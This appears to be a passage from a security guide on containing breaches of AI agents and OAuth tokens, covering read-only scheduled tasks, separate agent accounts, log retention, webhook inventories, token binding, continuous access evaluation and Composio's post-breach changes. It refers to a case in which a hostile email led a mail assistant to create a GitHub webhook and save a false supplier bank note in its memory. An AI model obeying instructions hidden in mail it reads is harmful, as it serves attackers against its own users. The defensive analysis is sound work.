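Read-only access may have limited the damage at Cryptio, whose accounting software reads data from companies' cryptocurrency accounts. Coin Insider's *Cryptio Urges Customers to Revoke Exchange API Keys After Security Breach* reports that in November 2026 an attacker tried to transfer customers' assets with some of the company's stored credentials, and that every attempt Cryptio identified failed. Cryptio normally uses read-only keys, but it hasn't said why the transfers failed. It still told customers to revoke every key, because even a read-only key exposes balances and transactions.

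Read-only access to mail is also enough to steal sign-in codes. *The modern attack chain*, an article by the security company Material Security in Help Net Security, proposes hiding password-reset links until the reader passes another identity check. Material sells a product that does this. A company can get much of the same benefit by replacing emailed codes and links with passkeys or an authenticator app, where its services allow it.

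It makes sense to run scheduled tasks read-only and allow changes only while the user is present. Someone who wants help answering mail needs more than a read-only agent, but many tasks that run unattended need only read access. One of these is Carol's morning summary, which the attacker used to create the GitHub webhook. If the company had run the summary through a read-only Gmail connection, a hostile email could have distorted the summary but couldn't have created the webhook. The email could still have planted the false note about the supplier's bank account, because the assistant saves notes in its own memory.

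### Give the agent its own account

Giving an agent its own account makes an attacker's changes easier to find, because the audit log shows the agent's actions under its own name. Colleagues can then share with it only the folders it needs. Carol's investigators never learned whether she or the assistant had opened the price list to anyone with the link. With a separate account, they could have found out from the log. Responders can also disable the agent's account without locking out the employee.

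The disadvantages are an extra licence and some inconvenience, since the agent can't see the user's mail unless someone forwards it or gives it access. Somebody also has to be responsible for the account, or it may become another forgotten credential.

### Keep logs longer, and somewhere else

Keeping logs for longer than the provider does helps investigators find the start of an attack. Storing a copy in a separate system also protects against an attacker who can delete the original.

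Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that on 21 October an attacker used three engineers' GitHub accounts to publish a malicious version of LiteLLM, a software package that gives programs access to many AI models. The attacker changed the release process with the first account, approved the change with the second, and deleted the workflow records with the third, which left investigators with fewer logs.

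Logs can also leak credentials. LiteLLM believes the attacker took the engineers' GitHub tokens from the logs of one of its own internal systems. The company has seen Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, include a user's GitHub token in a response. Any log that stores full responses would then contain the token. Companies that keep agent logs for a year should remove tokens before storing them and restrict who can read the logs.

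### Keep a list of webhooks, automations and grants

A list of every webhook, automation and grant helps a company find anything an attacker adds faster. It should record each item's owner, purpose, date and receiving address. The address is needed because an attacker can redirect an old webhook. An administrator can export the current settings every week and compare them with the list. If Carol's company had done this every Monday, it would have found the GitHub webhook on 9 March, three days after its creation, instead of after the alarm on 12 March.

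A list also makes old access easier to remove. The attacker who broke into Klue, a market-research software company, used a credential that reportedly dated from a limited pilot in 2022. The credential gave access to customers' data in services such as Salesforce, according to BetaKit's *Klue hack leads to customer data breach*.

Few organisations seem to keep such a list up to date. In a survey that Material Security published through The Hacker News, 80% of security leaders called unmanaged OAuth grants a critical or significant risk, but 45% of organisations did nothing to monitor them at scale. Another 33% relied on manual methods such as spreadsheets. These figures are weak evidence because Material sells automated monitoring and published them without a sample size or method.

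### Bind tokens to one client

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which means that a service accepts them from whoever presents them. A client-bound token works only together with a secret key that the legitimate application holds. One standard for this is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession):

1. The application creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. When it requests a token, it sends the public key and signs the request with the private key. The provider ties the token to that public key.
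3. For every later request, the application signs a short statement that includes the web address, the time and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The service checks the signature and refuses the request if it came from a different key.

A thief who has copied only the token can't use it, because they can't sign the statement in step three. Mutual TLS has the same effect, but the application proves its identity with a certificate when it opens the encrypted connection.

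This protection fails if the thief also gets the private key. The Drift attacker was inside the vendor's cloud environment and could have copied a key stored beside the tokens. Keeping the key in a system that signs requests but never releases the key would prevent such copying. An attacker who controlled the vendor's servers could still get requests signed, but only until the vendor removed the attacker's access.

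Customers can't add this protection alone, because the provider and the vendor both have to support it. Microsoft Entra still uses bearer access tokens, according to *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) by the German security company ERNW. Microsoft's Token Protection binds tokens to a user's device, so it wouldn't cover the copies on a vendor's server. ERNW also found gaps in Token Protection's default configuration.

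A simpler measure is to accept a token only from approved IP addresses, as Composio did with its keys. Slack offers this for API tokens.

### Continuous access evaluation and shared signals

Microsoft's continuous access evaluation shortens how long an access token keeps working after a responder revokes a session. Entra notifies services such as Exchange when an administrator disables an account, resets a password or revokes a user's refresh tokens. These services then refuse the existing token and send the application back to Entra, where the user must sign in again.

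Microsoft says that with continuous access evaluation, a service can take up to 15 minutes to refuse a token after its session is revoked. In tests in ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), this took from ten seconds for SharePoint and Teams to five minutes for Exchange. If a responder revokes a session at noon, Exchange should refuse the token by about 12:05, while a token without this feature could work until 13:00 or later.

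ERNW found support for continuous access evaluation in only 33 of the 740 Microsoft services it analysed. These include Exchange, SharePoint and Teams, where an office agent does much of its work, and Microsoft has since added Power Platform, which runs Power Automate flows. But Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) notes that applications can choose not to use the tokens that support it. A thief with a stolen refresh token could probably request an ordinary access token and use it for 60 to 90 minutes.

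Tokens that support continuous access evaluation can last up to 28 hours, because Microsoft relies on notifications to end them early. Microsoft doesn't support the feature for guest accounts, so responders may not be able to cut off guest access quickly.

For a company's own agents, Microsoft offers a version of continuous access evaluation that covers the application's identity. Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) says a disabled identity can lose access in minutes. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, this works only for requests to Microsoft Graph from applications that companies build for themselves.

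Microsoft's continuous access evaluation follows an OpenID Foundation standard that is part of the Shared Signals Framework. The framework lets one company's sign-in system notify another company's service that a session has ended, so an expenses tool could sign an employee out as soon as Entra revoked the employee's sessions. But Microsoft has no public interface that lets other companies' servers take part, according to Office 365 IT Pros, so responders still have to end many sessions in those companies' services by hand.

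### What Composio changed after its breach

Composio began hiding tokens in some API responses in April 2026, a month before the attack, and extended this to all accounts after the breach. Customers' programs now send requests through Composio, which attaches the token, so someone who steals a customer's API key can't use it to download tokens.

Composio now also stores its API keys only as hashes, as O'Leary explains in *Two questions every security review asks us* (2026). An attacker who copied the hashes couldn't sign in with them, as they could with the keys in the cache that the May attacker probably reached. Customers can limit each new key to particular actions and internet addresses.

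Composio encrypts stored tokens with a separate key for each project, and customers can arrange to hold the keys themselves. O'Leary says revoking the master key makes every credential "dead immediately", but this applies only to the encrypted copies. A token that a thief has already decrypted would keep working until the provider revoked it.

Deleting a connection in Composio doesn't revoke its token by default. The customer has to add the option `revoke_on_delete=true`, and the provider has to support revocation. Anyone who builds an agent on Composio should turn this option on before an incident, since a responder in a hurry could easily miss it.

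### What helps if the attacker controls the user's browser session

Several of these measures do nothing against a hijacked assistant extension, because it uses the user's own session:

| Measure | Effect on an agent hijacked in the user's session |
|---|---|
| Blocking outside forwarding | Still works, because the mail service enforces it |
| Administrator approval | Stops the agent from connecting an unapproved application, but not from acting in the session |
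| Narrow or read-only scopes | None, because the session has no scopes |
| Client-bound tokens | None, because the requests come from the user's real browser |
| Continuous access evaluation | None until an event such as a password reset or revocation |
| Separate account | Limits the agent to that account, if its browser profile is signed in to nothing else |
| Longer log retention | Preserves the evidence, though the log may show only the user's name |
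| List of webhooks and automations | Reveals additions, whoever made them |

A separate browser profile is worth the inconvenience for people who use an assistant extension. The agent's account should have no administrative rights, and the user's own mailbox should stay signed out in that profile. A hijacked agent could still misuse any file shared with its account, but it couldn't change the user's mail settings or read their sign-in codes.
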